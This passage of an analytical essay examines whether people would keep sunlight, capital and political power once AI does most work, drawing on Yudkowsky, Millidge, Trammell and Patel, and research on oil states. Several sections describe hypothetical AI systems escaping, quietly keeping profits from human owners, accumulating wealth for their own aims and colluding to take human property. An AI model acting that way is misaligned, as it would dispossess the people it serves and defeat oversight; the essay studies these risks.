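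Sparing Earth's sunlight could mean giving up more light than this calculation suggests. The Sun is much wider than Earth, so collectors closer to the Sun would have to leave a wide gap to avoid blocking part of its disc as seen from Earth. If they were as far out as Mercury, the gap would let through about 30,000 times as much light as Earth receives. On Arnault's scale, that would cost about $2.3 million instead of $77, which is still only about a thousandth of 1% of his fortune.

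A more important problem is that the fraction applies only after an AI has access to the whole of the Sun's output. Until an AI can build much in space, nearly everything it can use is on Earth. Leaving people their farmland, mines and power plants would mean giving up a large share of what was available. People would have to get through this period before the size of the Solar System could help them.

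Yudkowsky argues that an AI might want all the sunlight because companies would not settle for one that wanted little. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Not everyone stops working after earning a million dollars, and even a lazy AI might create a harder-working one to serve it. This makes it plausible that at least one AI would want more, provided that nobody prevents companies from building such systems and that other AIs don't stop it.

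### Concern, charity and deterrence

One reply is that an AI might care about people slightly, and that this could be enough. A billionth of its resources would cover the $77 version of the gap twice over, though not the $2.3 million version. Yudkowsky responds that an AI that cared about people wouldn't need a large Solar System to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

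He is right that the Solar System's size can't give an AI a motive to spare people. But the less an AI would lose by sparing them, the weaker that motive has to be, so the size does help if the AI has any concern for people at all. It is still unclear whether training would produce that concern. An AI trained on human writing and rewarded for helping people might well learn some. It might also learn to care about something slightly different, such as getting approving messages, which it could produce without any people.

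Another reply is that rich people do pay for things they don't need. In 2019, Arnault's family and his company LVMH pledged 200 million euros to rebuild Notre-Dame cathedral, nearly three million times as much as $77. Yudkowsky says his comparison is meant to show only that people don't spend money on goals they have no interest in, and doesn't deny that Arnault is generous. He notes that almost everything depends on the words "if he wanted to".

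The comparison is also a little unfair, because people on Earth already have sunlight and would be asking the AI not to take it, rather than asking for a gift. Many people who would never give a stranger $77 would also never steal $77 from one. An AI might similarly have learned to respect what belongs to others, even if it felt no particular affection for them. But a completely indifferent AI wouldn't have this respect either, so people would have no such protection from it.

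People might instead try to bargain for sunlight, but trade wouldn't be enough if the sunlight were worth more to the AI than anything people could make with it, for the same reasons that limit comparative advantage. Yudkowsky compares such bargaining to trying to sell Arnault a cookie for $77 when he can buy the same cookie elsewhere for much less.

People might be able to keep their sunlight by threatening the AI, even if they had nothing to trade for it. The sunlight would be such a small part of what the AI had that even a tiny risk of losing everything could outweigh the gain from taking it. If a fight with people had a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying everything the AI owned, the expected loss would be about twice the value of the sunlight in the $77 version. But leaving people alone could be risky too, since they might build a rival superintelligence. If the AI thought that was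 more dangerous than a fight, the same calculation would give it a reason to attack.

Weaker agents can also make themselves hard to fight. A talk summary on Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems (2009), suggests that they could make their structure and behaviour so complicated that a stronger competitor would waste resources trying to understand them. Setting a hard problem is often easier than solving one, so some weaker agents might survive alongside stronger ones. People can't redesign their bodies in this way, but they could defend themselves with machines that are hard to predict or disable.

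People would have their best chance to bargain while AI still needed them. They could offer to keep the power plants and chip factories running if the AI promised to leave them enough land and energy later. The AI would have a reason to break that promise once it could do without them, unless it had come to value keeping its word for its own sake. Bostrom points out that an agent might deliberately adopt such a goal, and let others verify it, to make deals it couldn't otherwise get. For this to work, people would need a reliable way to inspect an AI's goals before they gave up their leverage.

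## Whether owning capital would keep people in control

People already own nearly all the world's land, buildings and machines, so they would not have to bargain for everything. If AI did all the work, the income that now goes to workers would go to the owners of the machines. As long as those owners were people, they could live on dividends, interest and rent, as retired people live on their savings. In Restrepo's model, wages and rents together rise even if land is scarce, and people who also owned compute would do better still, because most income goes to the owners of compute.

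Whether capital income could replace wages depends on how widely people share ownership of capital, and it could keep them in control only if they remain the owners.

### Who owns capital now

The richest 0.001% of people, fewer than 60,000, own three times as much as the poorest half of humanity, according to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*. The richest tenth own 75% of the world's wealth and the poorest half own 2%, according to the Irish Examiner's article on the same report, *Just 0.001% hold three times the wealth of poorest half of humanity*. Bloomberg's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025) puts the average wealth of someone in the poorest half at about €6,500. A 5% return on that would yield €325 a year, less than a euro a day.

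Rapid growth could make up for some of this. The poorest half now receive less than 10% of the world's income. If wages disappeared and they received 2% of all income, matching their share of the world's wealth, world output would have to rise as much as fivefold before they were as well off as they are today. Full automation might well achieve that. But this estimate holds only if their assets earn the same rate of return as everyone else's, and people who own nothing would get nothing however much output grew.

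Poorer people's assets may earn less. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that the richest 1% of US households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Roughly half of what the poorer half of Americans own is real estate, mostly their homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy. Most of its value comes from the building and from being near other people rather than the land itself, since the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Owning a house protects people from rising rents, but it doesn't give them income to buy food.

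### Inequality among human owners

In 2013, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past because, as long as machines needed people to operate them, adding machines lowered the return on each one and raised wages, which kept inequality from growing without limit. Robots that could work without people would remove this check on inequality.

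Small differences in families' returns and spending could then lead to large gaps in wealth. Suppose one family earns 12% a year on its wealth and reinvests everything, while another earns 10% and spends 4% of its wealth. The first family's wealth grows 6 percentage points faster each year, so the ratio between the two fortunes doubles about every 12 years. Today, a daughter of the second family might catch up by becoming a surgeon or founding a company, but in this scenario machines would do both jobs better.

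Rich families have reason to expect higher returns than other people, because new firms often grow fastest while they are private, when most people can't buy their shares. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, which Trammell and Patel link to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value. AI might make these firms easier to value or let small savers pool their money, but Trammell and Patel doubt it would close the gap in returns completely.

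The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital became equally productive, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. It would rise further if shares did better than houses, since the Gini coefficient for share ownership is probably well above 0.9. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

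Poor countries might also stop catching up with rich ones. They have grown by importing equipment and techniques that make their workers more productive, but this would no longer help much if machines didn't need workers. Owning mines and oil fields would only partly make up for the loss, because natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own some of them, including about half of those in South Africa.

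Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that Trammell and Patel skip over a likely intermediate stage. Capital's share of income could rise to 70% or 80% and then level off, because people invest only while the return makes up for the wait and for the falling value of their machines. If an AI chip loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3% on top, another chip has to return 33%, however many chips already exist. But chips lose much of that value because better ones arrive, and the better chips also let each dollar of new investment buy more computing. Even if Albrecht is right about where capital's share levels off, a share of 80% would leave most income with the people who own most of the capital.

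He makes a stronger objection to their remedy, a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they will respond by building fewer machines, and people who still work with machines will earn less. This would do real harm while most people lived on wages, but little once wages had shrunk to almost nothing.

Some critics ask why inequality would matter in a world of such wealth. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* suggests that people who can have every material thing they want would not need to own the robots. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, says he would happily be a thousand times richer while others owned galaxies, as long as he could enjoy his money in peace. That condition matters because he also accepts that very rich people can turn wealth into political power. Someone who owned a millionth of a robot company might live well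 on the dividends but have no say in what the robots did.

Zvi's main complaint is that Trammell and Patel assume too much. They assume that people will keep owning most capital, that people will keep making sensible decisions about it while AI outthinks them, and that everyone will respect property rights, even over whole galaxies. A commenter on the essay, evidently one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, also thinks AI systems will end up with the capital, and cites an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge.

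### Millidge's argument

Millidge starts from a world in which people own all the capital and nobody uses force. He then gives several reasons why they would still lose most of it, or lose control of it:

1. **New kinds of capital appear.** Before the Industrial Revolution, most capital was farmland. Factories and railways earned much more and could grow much faster, so people who started with little overtook the landowners. AI could similarly create valuable assets that hardly anyone owns today.
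2. **Nobody can own a share of everything new.** An index fund buys companies that are already large and publicly traded, but in a period of upheaval much of the growth comes from new ones. Many of these need little outside money, because they can reinvest their first profits.
3. **Investors don't know what new assets are worth.** They therefore can't claim all of the gains, and some of the value leaks to the people or systems that do know.
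4. **Small losses accumulate.** If newcomers keep even 1% of the value in each round of growth, and reinvest it, the original owners' share keeps shrinking.
5. **Managers have more control than owners.** Managers know their own company in detail and spend all their time on it, while a typical shareholder owns a little of hundreds of companies. AI managers would also think faster than the shareholders and coordinate more easily with one another.

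Land gives the clearest example of the third step. Suppose a landlord knows that a farm produces £100 a year more than a tenant needs to live on. He can charge nearly all of it as rent, because other tenants would take the farm at that price. An industrialist realises that a factory on the same land would bring in £1,000 a year after all costs except rent. If the landlord doesn't know this and his neighbours offer similar land for £120, the industrialist pays £120 and keeps £880. An AI system that understood a new industry better than investors did could bargain with them in the same way.

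Millidge thinks living standards would probably rise even for people whose share of the economy was shrinking towards zero. He guesses, without giving data, that less than half of the value created in today's economy goes to established owners. Even if he is right, the newcomers who receive the rest are people, so a founder who overtakes an old family changes which humans are rich but not humanity's share. Established owners' losses would reduce that share only if AI systems could keep what they gain.

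### What happened to the landowners

Millidge's main historical evidence is the decline of the European landed aristocracy. When the Industrial Revolution began, landowners had most of the capital and controlled politics, yet within two centuries they had become a minor force. One objection is that the heirs of many noble families are still rich.

The best figures are for Britain. In *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, Bond and Morton (2024) found estate values for 3,074 of the 4,014 hereditary peers who died in those years. Average wealth in today's money fell from over £20 million in the early 20th century to about £5 million, according to *The British aristocracy*, the researchers' summary in The Conversation. Even so, the typical peer in every decade died a millionaire by 2018 standards.

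The timing of the decline in peers' wealth doesn't fit Millidge's account very well. Farmland lost almost two-thirds of its value between the late 19th and early 20th centuries, but peers' wealth rose faster than prices in that time. Bond and Morton find that the decline began with men who inherited their titles around 1922, well over a century after industrialisation started. Peers' decline closely followed that of rich people in general. The richest 1% of Britons owned about 70% of the country's wealth at the end of the 19th century and less than 20% in the early 1980s, so industrialists' families lost ground too.

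Taxes probably explain part of the fall. The top rate of inheritance tax doubled from 20% to 40% in 1920 and eventually reached 80%. But high rates also gave peers more reason to give money away early or put it into trusts, which the records leave out, so the actual fall was probably smaller than the recorded one.

The records are an imperfect test of Millidge's theory for other reasons too. They begin in 1858, decades after industrialists started getting rich, and the peerage later admitted some newly rich men, whose fortunes raise the average. Bond and Morton also leave out land that family settlements prevented a peer from selling, including many of the largest estates. Their measure of wealth therefore excludes much of the land that lost value, although it would still reflect income from that land.

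British peers were also an unusually rich and lucky part of the nobility. There were 322 English and Scottish peers in 1707, while 18th-century Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles, many of whom owned little. In France and Russia, many nobles who did own land lost their estates in revolutions. Looking only at today's dukes therefore probably overstates how well nobles kept their wealth.

Wealth in England tends to fade slowly. Clark and Cummins (2014) followed families with rare surnames from 1858 to 2012 and estimated that 70% to 75% of a family's advantage or disadvantage in wealth passes to the next generation, measured on a logarithmic scale. On average, a family with ten times the typical wealth would still have about one and a half times the typical wealth five generations later. But families also pass on education and connections, which would be worth much less if AI did all the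 work.

Hereditary peers were Britain's ruling class until the beginning of the 20th century, largely because they controlled the House of Lords. They lost much of their wealth only after losing that power, partly through taxes they could no longer block. Millidge expects people to lose economic power first and keep political power for longer. The British example suggests that owners can stay rich for generations after others overtake them, but that their wealth becomes vulnerable once other people write the laws.

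### How fast a share could shrink

People's share of wealth can shrink only if AI systems can own wealth or effectively control it. Legal ownership may not be necessary. A charitable trust could let an AI choose its investments and spend almost nothing on people, and a company's human shareholders might never succeed in changing what its AI managers do. On paper, the wealth would still belong to people or serve them.

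Suppose that people control 99% of all wealth, AI systems control 1%, and both earn the same return. People also want to spend some of their wealth on food, houses and holidays, so suppose they spend 3% of it a year more than the AI-controlled owners do. After t years, with a growth gap of g, the ratio of people's wealth to AI-controlled wealth is

99 · e^(−gt)

The two are equal when t = ln(99)/g, which is about 153 years if g is 3%. If people also earned lower returns, widening the gap to 10 percentage points, it would take about 46 years.

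| Share people start with | Years until AI controls half, with a gap of 3 points | With a gap of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73 | 22 |
| 99% | 153 | 46 |
| 99.9% | 230 | 69 |

Starting with a larger share of wealth gives people surprisingly little extra time. At a gap of 3 points, reducing AI's starting wealth to a tenth adds about 77 years, whereas halving the gap doubles the time.

People could become enormously rich during those years. If AI-controlled wealth grew by 10% a year and people's by 7%, people would have tens of thousands of times their starting wealth after 153 years. They could buy almost anything that factories can make more of. But for land and other things in fixed supply, their share of total wealth would matter more, because they would have to bid against other owners of wealth.

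People's share of wealth would shrink faster through leaks to AI-controlled owners than through spending. In the example, people use up the extra 3%, so those owners don't receive it. If 3% of people's wealth instead passed to those owners each year, as fees or as profits that AI managers kept for themselves, people's share would fall from 99% to half in about 23 years. With a return of 10% a year, people would be losing about a third of their investment income. In a faster-growing economy with a return of 100% a year, AI managers could cause the same decline by keeping only about 3% of that income.

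Spending might not reduce people's share to nothing, because the percentage of their wealth that they spend could fall over time. Someone a thousand times richer than today might struggle to spend 3% of their wealth. If the extra spending started at 3% of wealth and that percentage itself fell by 5% a year, people's share would never drop below about 98%.

Some people also save much more than others. Suppose that one percent of people's original wealth belonged to families or foundations that spent no more than the AI-controlled owners. Their wealth would grow as fast as that of the AI-controlled owners, and they would eventually hold about half of all wealth, even if everyone else's share shrank to almost nothing. Trammell and Patel expect the future to belong to such savers, including trusts whose founders forbid their heirs to spend the money quickly. Most people would have little control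 over these fortunes, and if AI managed the trusts, even the heirs might have little.

### Loyal AI and stable property law

AI systems that reliably served their owners would prevent the main way owners lose wealth. They would negotiate for the owners, find new investments and report honestly on what each was worth. One reader of Millidge's argument compared this to an Industrial Revolution in which aristocrats had industrialists and workers in proportion to their share of the capital, all devoted to enriching them. Under those conditions, the aristocrats would have declined little, if at all.

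Trammell and Patel effectively assume loyalty of this kind. Today, founders with good ideas build new fortunes, which keeps old ones from taking over completely. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop when the entrepreneurs are AIs, "pieces of capital" that investors own and leave to their children. Millidge's AI entrepreneurs instead keep some of their gains, as human founders do. The two accounts start from similar economics but reach opposite conclusions about who ends up with the wealth. Trammell and Patel's loyal AI leaves it with the richest and most patient people, while Millidge's AI accumulates it for its own purposes.

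Companies mostly have a commercial reason to build loyal AI, because few would knowingly pay for a system that kept part of the profits. Millidge himself sees little economic reason to build AI that works for itself. He expects such systems to come from mistakes, malicious developers, or companies giving useful systems a little more freedom each year. But once a few of them could earn money and copy themselves, they could grow even if nearly all other AI stayed loyal. As the table shows, a starting share of 0.1% might be enough if they also grew faster than everyone else.

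AI would also have to stay loyal while its owners compete with one another. If close supervision slows AI down, owners who supervise it less will tend to get richer and know less about what it is doing. They would keep the income as long as the AI stayed loyal, but they would be poorly placed to notice if it became disloyal.

Even AI systems with their own aims might want to keep property law stable. They would have contracts to enforce and assets to protect from one another, and taking everything from human owners might make weaker AI systems fear they would be next. Zvi mentions a proposal by Guive Assadi to let AI own property so that it has a stake in the legal system. He replies that AI would then accumulate nearly all capital even if it respected human property. AI owners could also agree to take people's property while still respecting one another's claims. According to Zvi, this has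 often happened to groups with wealth but little power.

Whether AI would do this depends partly on how easily the law could treat human owners separately from AI owners. Taking people's property would disrupt everyone's business if people and AI systems held shares in the same companies through the same funds. But if people mainly owned farmland and old houses, AI systems could take these without affecting their own property.

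Property rights also last only while someone enforces them. Yudkowsky, whom Zvi quotes, compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. This is too dismissive while people still run the courts and the police, but it applies once they don't. If a company's AI managers stop paying dividends, a shareholder can sue, a judge can order the company to pay, and officers can seize its data centre if it refuses. If machines replaced the judge and the officers too, her shares would be worth only what those who controlled the machines chose to let her have.

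## What governments do when they no longer need their citizens' work

A court order to pay shareholders works only if officers will enforce it and the government wants them to. Modern governments protect property, run schools and hold elections, but they also depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices, serve as soldiers and obey the law. AI could end most of that dependence. Whether governments would then treat people worse depends on how much of what they now do for people results from needing them.

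### What rulers needed people for

The sociologist Charles Tilly's 1990 book *Coercion, Capital, and European States* is a well-known account of this dependence. European rulers spent centuries preparing for war, which took money, men and supplies that their subjects didn't want to give up. Rulers could seize some of these by force, but resistance made force expensive, so they also bargained. In return for taxes and soldiers, they accepted parliaments and courts and, much later, paid for pensions and schools.

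Governments sometimes invested in people without bargaining with them. Prussia ordered all children to attend school in 1763, when its king answered to no voters. During the Boer War, British army doctors rejected so many volunteers as unfit that politicians became alarmed about the nation's health, and in 1906 Parliament allowed local authorities to provide school meals. A government with an army of machines would not have that reason to feed children.

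Tilly thought that many states founded after 1945 had skipped the bargaining. Their rulers could get weapons and money from a superpower or from exporting raw materials, so they needed less from the population. In many of these countries, the army took power.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explained the spread of voting differently in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). In their theory, 19th-century elites feared revolution but could not make believable promises to prevent one. Suppose, for illustration, that poor people can organise a revolt in one year out of ten, and that the elite would pay them 10 in those years and nothing in others. Over ten years, starting with one in which they can revolt, the poor can expect 19, which is 10 at once and an average of 1 in each of the next nine years. If a revolution would bring them 4 a year, or 40 in total, they will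 revolt. The elite therefore gives them the vote, which might bring them 5 a year, or 50 in total, because they would still have it after the danger to the elite had passed.

If machines could put down any revolt, this elite would have no reason to offer money or votes. Taking away votes that people already had would be harder, because it would require a coup, and coups can fail. But coups often fail because soldiers refuse to take part, so machines could make them easier too.

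Britain's Reform Act of 1832 fits the theory fairly well, since riots and fear of revolution helped persuade Parliament to pass it. Other cases don't, such as New Zealand's decision to give women the vote in 1893. Campaigners had collected nearly 32,000 signatures, and nobody expected women to overthrow the government. People also won the vote through persuasion and party politics, and AI would not necessarily weaken either.

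### Why soldiers matter more than taxes

Kulveit and colleagues discuss what citizens contribute to the state through taxes, the security forces and the legal system. They argue that a government that got its revenue from AI would have less reason to support education and human innovation, and that people would lose one of the main sources of their political influence.

Lost revenue is the easier problem for a government to solve. On average across the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, personal income taxes and social security contributions together bring in about half of tax revenue, while taxes on companies bring in little more than a tenth. If machines did all the work, the government could tax their owners instead, and its budget might grow. People could still vote the government out or refuse to obey it.

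Citizens would lose much of their power over the government if it no longer needed human soldiers and police, who can refuse an order or carry it out badly. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament building. Lawmakers climbed over the fence to get in, and within about three hours they voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Yoon made the attempt even though his government depended on taxpayers, and he failed partly because he relied on reluctant troops rather than machines that would have followed orders and blocked the doors.

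Rulers have long looked for forces that won't sympathise with a crowd. Bahrain's royal family is Sunni and most of its subjects are Shia. The family recruits many of its police and soldiers from Pakistan and other countries. When protesters occupied a square in the capital in 2011, it also called in troops from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and it stayed in power. Few rulers can hire enough reliable foreigners to control a large country, but automated forces could remove that limit.

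Much would depend on whether AI replaced most other workers before it replaced soldiers, police and civil servants. If it did, a government that wanted to abandon its citizens would still need the help of people whose own families were losing out. If AI replaced the security forces first, people could lose their political power while they still had jobs.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that dictators will not benefit in the long run, and points out that hackers and hostile AI agents can attack a government's systems from anywhere in the world. States keep people in line with threats of punishment and appeals to loyalty, honour and sacrifice, none of which would motivate an AI agent. A dictator might therefore lose control of an automated army more suddenly than of a human one. But his citizens wouldn't necessarily gain control of it, and might instead be ruled by a hacker or the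 few engineers who maintained the system.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply this reasoning to companies as well as governments. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people earn money for them and can threaten their hold on power. Governments build schools and roads partly because educated people with good transport produce more and pay more tax. Technology companies gave programmers free meals and did their laundry because programmers were scarce and valuable.

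Oil weakens the first reason. A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource and little from taxing its citizens' work. Its rulers need enough roads and engineers to get the oil to a port, but a better school in a distant village earns them nothing. Many researchers blame such incentives for the resource curse, the tendency of some resource-rich countries to grow slowly and govern badly. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect, which they call the intelligence curse, because AI also takes enormous investment, a few companies and states will probably control it, and it can produce revenue without most of the population.

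They expect AI to be worse than oil in two respects. Oil runs out, so rulers have some reason to prepare their people for other work, whereas AI keeps improving. Oil revenue also pays for soldiers and officials but doesn't replace them, as AI could.

The argument also applies to jobs that people expect to stay human. Parents may always prefer human teachers, but someone has to pay for the school. If educated children no longer brought in revenue, the government would have less reason to pay, and parents without wages couldn't pay either. A government that taxed its AI companies heavily to give everyone an income might also fall behind rivals that spent the money on more AI.

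Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75%. Drago and Laine would see a shift towards similar reliance on AI as a sign that the curse had begun.

That figure would show that the government's incentives had changed, but not that it had stopped caring for people. Pensioners pay some tax, but no government expects to profit from making them more productive. Italy and Japan still spend more on pensions than on education. Pensioners vote, workers expect to retire, and many people think that a decent country supports the old. So democratic governments don't distribute money simply by economic return. However, no democracy has had an electorate in which almost everybody lived on government payments, with hardly any workers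 to share their interests.

### The evidence about oil and democracy

If governments give people a say mainly because they need their taxes, countries with a lot of oil should be less democratic than similar countries without it. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and estimated a formula that, in simplified form, is

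democracy = b₁·oil + b₂·minerals + b₃·log(income) + b₄·Islam + b₅·OECD + b₆·earlier democracy

Oil and minerals are measured as exports as a percentage of the economy, Islam is the Muslim share of the population, and OECD shows whether a country belongs to that group. The variables on the right side of the formula that change from year to year are measured five years earlier, which reduces the risk of mistaking an effect of democracy for a cause. Ross also allowed for events that affected the whole world in a given year.

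His estimate of b₁ was about −0.035. A country whose oil exports were worth 45% of its economy, roughly Kuwait's level in 1995, would therefore score about 1.5 points lower after five years than a similar country without oil. Since b₆ was about 0.25, part of each loss carries over into later scores, and the gap would grow to about 2 points if nothing else changed.

Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money from it goes to private owners. Oil also had a larger effect in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800, a discovery that added $10 billion of exports a year would lower the score by 0.93 points. If the average income were $8,000, the same discovery would lower the score by only 0.16 points.

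Ross found less evidence about why oil has this effect. He considered three explanations: low taxes and generous spending might keep people from demanding a say in government, oil might pay for repression, or growth based on oil might fail to create the educated, specialised workforce that tends to demand democracy. The estimated effect of oil shrank by 17% when he controlled for the share of revenue from personal and business taxes, but by only 6% when he controlled for military spending. It grew slightly when he controlled for the number of soldiers. This is weak evidence for repression, the explanation that matters most for AI, although the size of an army is a poor measure of whether its soldiers would fire on a crowd.

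A bigger problem is that oil states may be undemocratic for other reasons, such as their history. One way to control for permanent differences between countries is to compare each country only with itself over time. Ross reports in a footnote that when he did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect on democracy.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compiled much longer histories, some going back to 1800, to make such comparisons properly. They plotted 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. As resource income grew, democracy seemed to decline in only eight of them and to increase in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern. When they compared each of 163 countries with itself over time and allowed for income, civil war and the spread of democracy among neighbours, more oil income went with more democracy.

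*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and argued that oil's effect had changed. For most of those two centuries, few countries produced much oil. Only four produced more than $100 worth per person in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until governments nationalised the industry, mainly in the 1970s. In countries that nationalised, the government's share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974, according to one study the paper cites.

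Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships that produced less than $100 of oil per person became democracies more than twice as often as those that produced more. Those below $500 did so five times as often as those above it. Many oil states also became somewhat more democratic after 1980, which is why Haber and Menaldo found no sign that oil hinders democracy when they looked at each state separately. But countries without oil became more democratic by a much larger margin.

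The result still held when Andersen and Ross compared each country only with itself, though its size depended on the year they chose for the break. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's score, on a scale from 0 to 100, by about one point over five years with a 1980 break and by 4.7 points with a 1984 break. They acknowledge that they can't prove nationalisation was the cause.

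Oil's effect on democracy varies from place to place. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that oil-rich countries in Latin America were more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. He argues this is because oil money lets a government help the poor without taxing the rich as heavily, which gives the rich less reason to fear democracy. Revenue from AI could have the same effect where the owners of other wealth still held power.

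In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. This is narrower than the claim that oil destroys democracy. Andersen and Ross say that other studies find no average effect on countries that are already democratic.

If Andersen and Ross are right about nationalisation, a government's independence from its citizens depends on who receives the money. Oil did little to free rulers from their citizens while foreign companies took most of the profit. AI profits now go to private companies too, so a government would gain this independence only by taxing those companies or taking them over. Until then, it might depend less on its citizens and more on a few companies.

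### Comfort without power

Oil states also differ greatly in how well their people live. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country received a little over $8,000 of resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) is therefore wrong to say that most citizens of oil states such as Oman live in abject poverty.

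Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share oil money when they fear for their survival. Oman's sultan, for example, shared it after coming to power during a rebellion in the south. In early 2011, when protests spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, wages and benefits. Drago and Laine don't find this reassuring, because a ruler who gives people money out of fear can stop when the fear passes. AI surveillance and armed drones might permanently remove the threat of revolt.

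The elected governments of Norway and Alaska share oil money with the public. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and parliament decides how much of it to spend on public services. Alaska pays each resident a dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. In 2016, the governor cut it by about half because the state was short of money, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans had no guaranteed right to the money, but they could vote on who controlled it, and the governor's successor won the next election after promising larger payments.

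| | Do citizens share in the oil money? | Can they vote out the government? |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Yes, mainly through public services | Yes |
| Alaska | Yes, through services and a cash dividend | Yes |
| Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia | Yes, through services, subsidies and government jobs | No |
| Equatorial Guinea | Very little | No |

A high living standard is poor evidence that people have influence. Someone who receives free health care in Qatar may be better off than a voter in a poor democracy, but can do much less if the emir decides to cut it. Kuwait had an elected parliament that could question ministers and force them out. When the emir suspended it in May 2024, Kuwaitis lost most of their say over their state benefits, although they kept receiving them.

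The Gulf states also complicate the idea that governments treat people well because they need their work. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine out of ten residents are foreigners, and they do most of the work. The economy would collapse without them, yet they have far fewer rights and benefits than citizens, whose work it could more easily do without. As individuals, foreign workers have little power because employers can replace any one of them and the government can deport those who strike.

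Citizens in the Gulf do better because rulers want their loyalty and share family and tribal ties with them, and because both see the oil as belonging to the nation. These reasons could remain after rulers stop needing their citizens' work. But Gulf rulers still need citizens to serve as officers and officials, and not to rebel, so the Gulf is not an example of a government that treats people well without needing anything from them.

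### How far the comparison with oil holds

The comparison with oil states may overstate the danger from AI, because most of them were poor or undemocratic before they had oil revenue. The leading AI companies are mostly in the United States, which had elections and independent courts long before those companies existed. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil, with honest officials and a free press. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that countries that were already fairly democratic avoided the political damage oil did elsewhere. Ross also found that oil does less harm in rich countries, which is another reason for hope.

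However, established institutions don't always survive. Venezuela had held competitive elections since 1958 and nationalised its oil in 1976, but its presidents later took control of the courts and the electoral authority, and it became a dictatorship. Oil money helped these presidents buy support while they weakened the institutions that could have stopped them. Oil alone can't explain the change, since the country had been a democracy with oil for forty years.

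Voters would keep their formal power even if nobody needed their work. A party that promised to share the proceeds of AI could win an election as easily as a party that promises higher pensions today, and it would have much more to share. But an election changes who governs only if defeated leaders leave office, and they may leave partly because they doubt that soldiers and officials would help them stay.

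Norway can't show whether democracy would survive if the state didn't need its citizens' work, because Norwegians still work, pay most of the taxes and serve as conscripts. Every oil state that researchers have studied also needed people to run its wells and its army, so the evidence from these states could understate the danger of AI. Ross notes that the shah of Iran had spent much of the country's oil income on the military. Late in 1978, the oil workers went on strike and cut production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to a small fraction of that. In February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, and the government fell. It could have survived the strike and the loss of the army's support if its wells and soldiers had been automated.

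## What competition selects for, and what happens to human values

A government with automated wells and soldiers might still look after its citizens out of habit or affection. But this would cost money, and a rival that spent the same money on more machines would grow faster. As in Alexander's traps, firms and AI systems would face the same pressure to give up anything people value that uses resources without bringing a competitive advantage.

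Economic irrelevance could therefore matter even to people who never ran short of money. Workers need sleep and want weekends, jokes and friends, and a firm that allows none of this loses its staff or gets bad work from them. Leisure and friendship survive in competitive economies partly because firms need workers who want them. If machines can do the work without leisure or friendship, allowing for them costs firms money and brings them no benefit.

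Human values might still do well without human labour. In a July 2025 talk called *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of parents who hire a guard because they love their children. The guard does the work, but it serves the parents' values. AI could similarly do the work for people, who would then spend the proceeds on what they cared about. Carlsmith thinks AI will eventually outcompete people at almost all kinds of labour. He asks whether values such as joy, beauty and concern for the weak would be outcompeted too, even with excellent AI working for them.

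### A small handicap over many rounds

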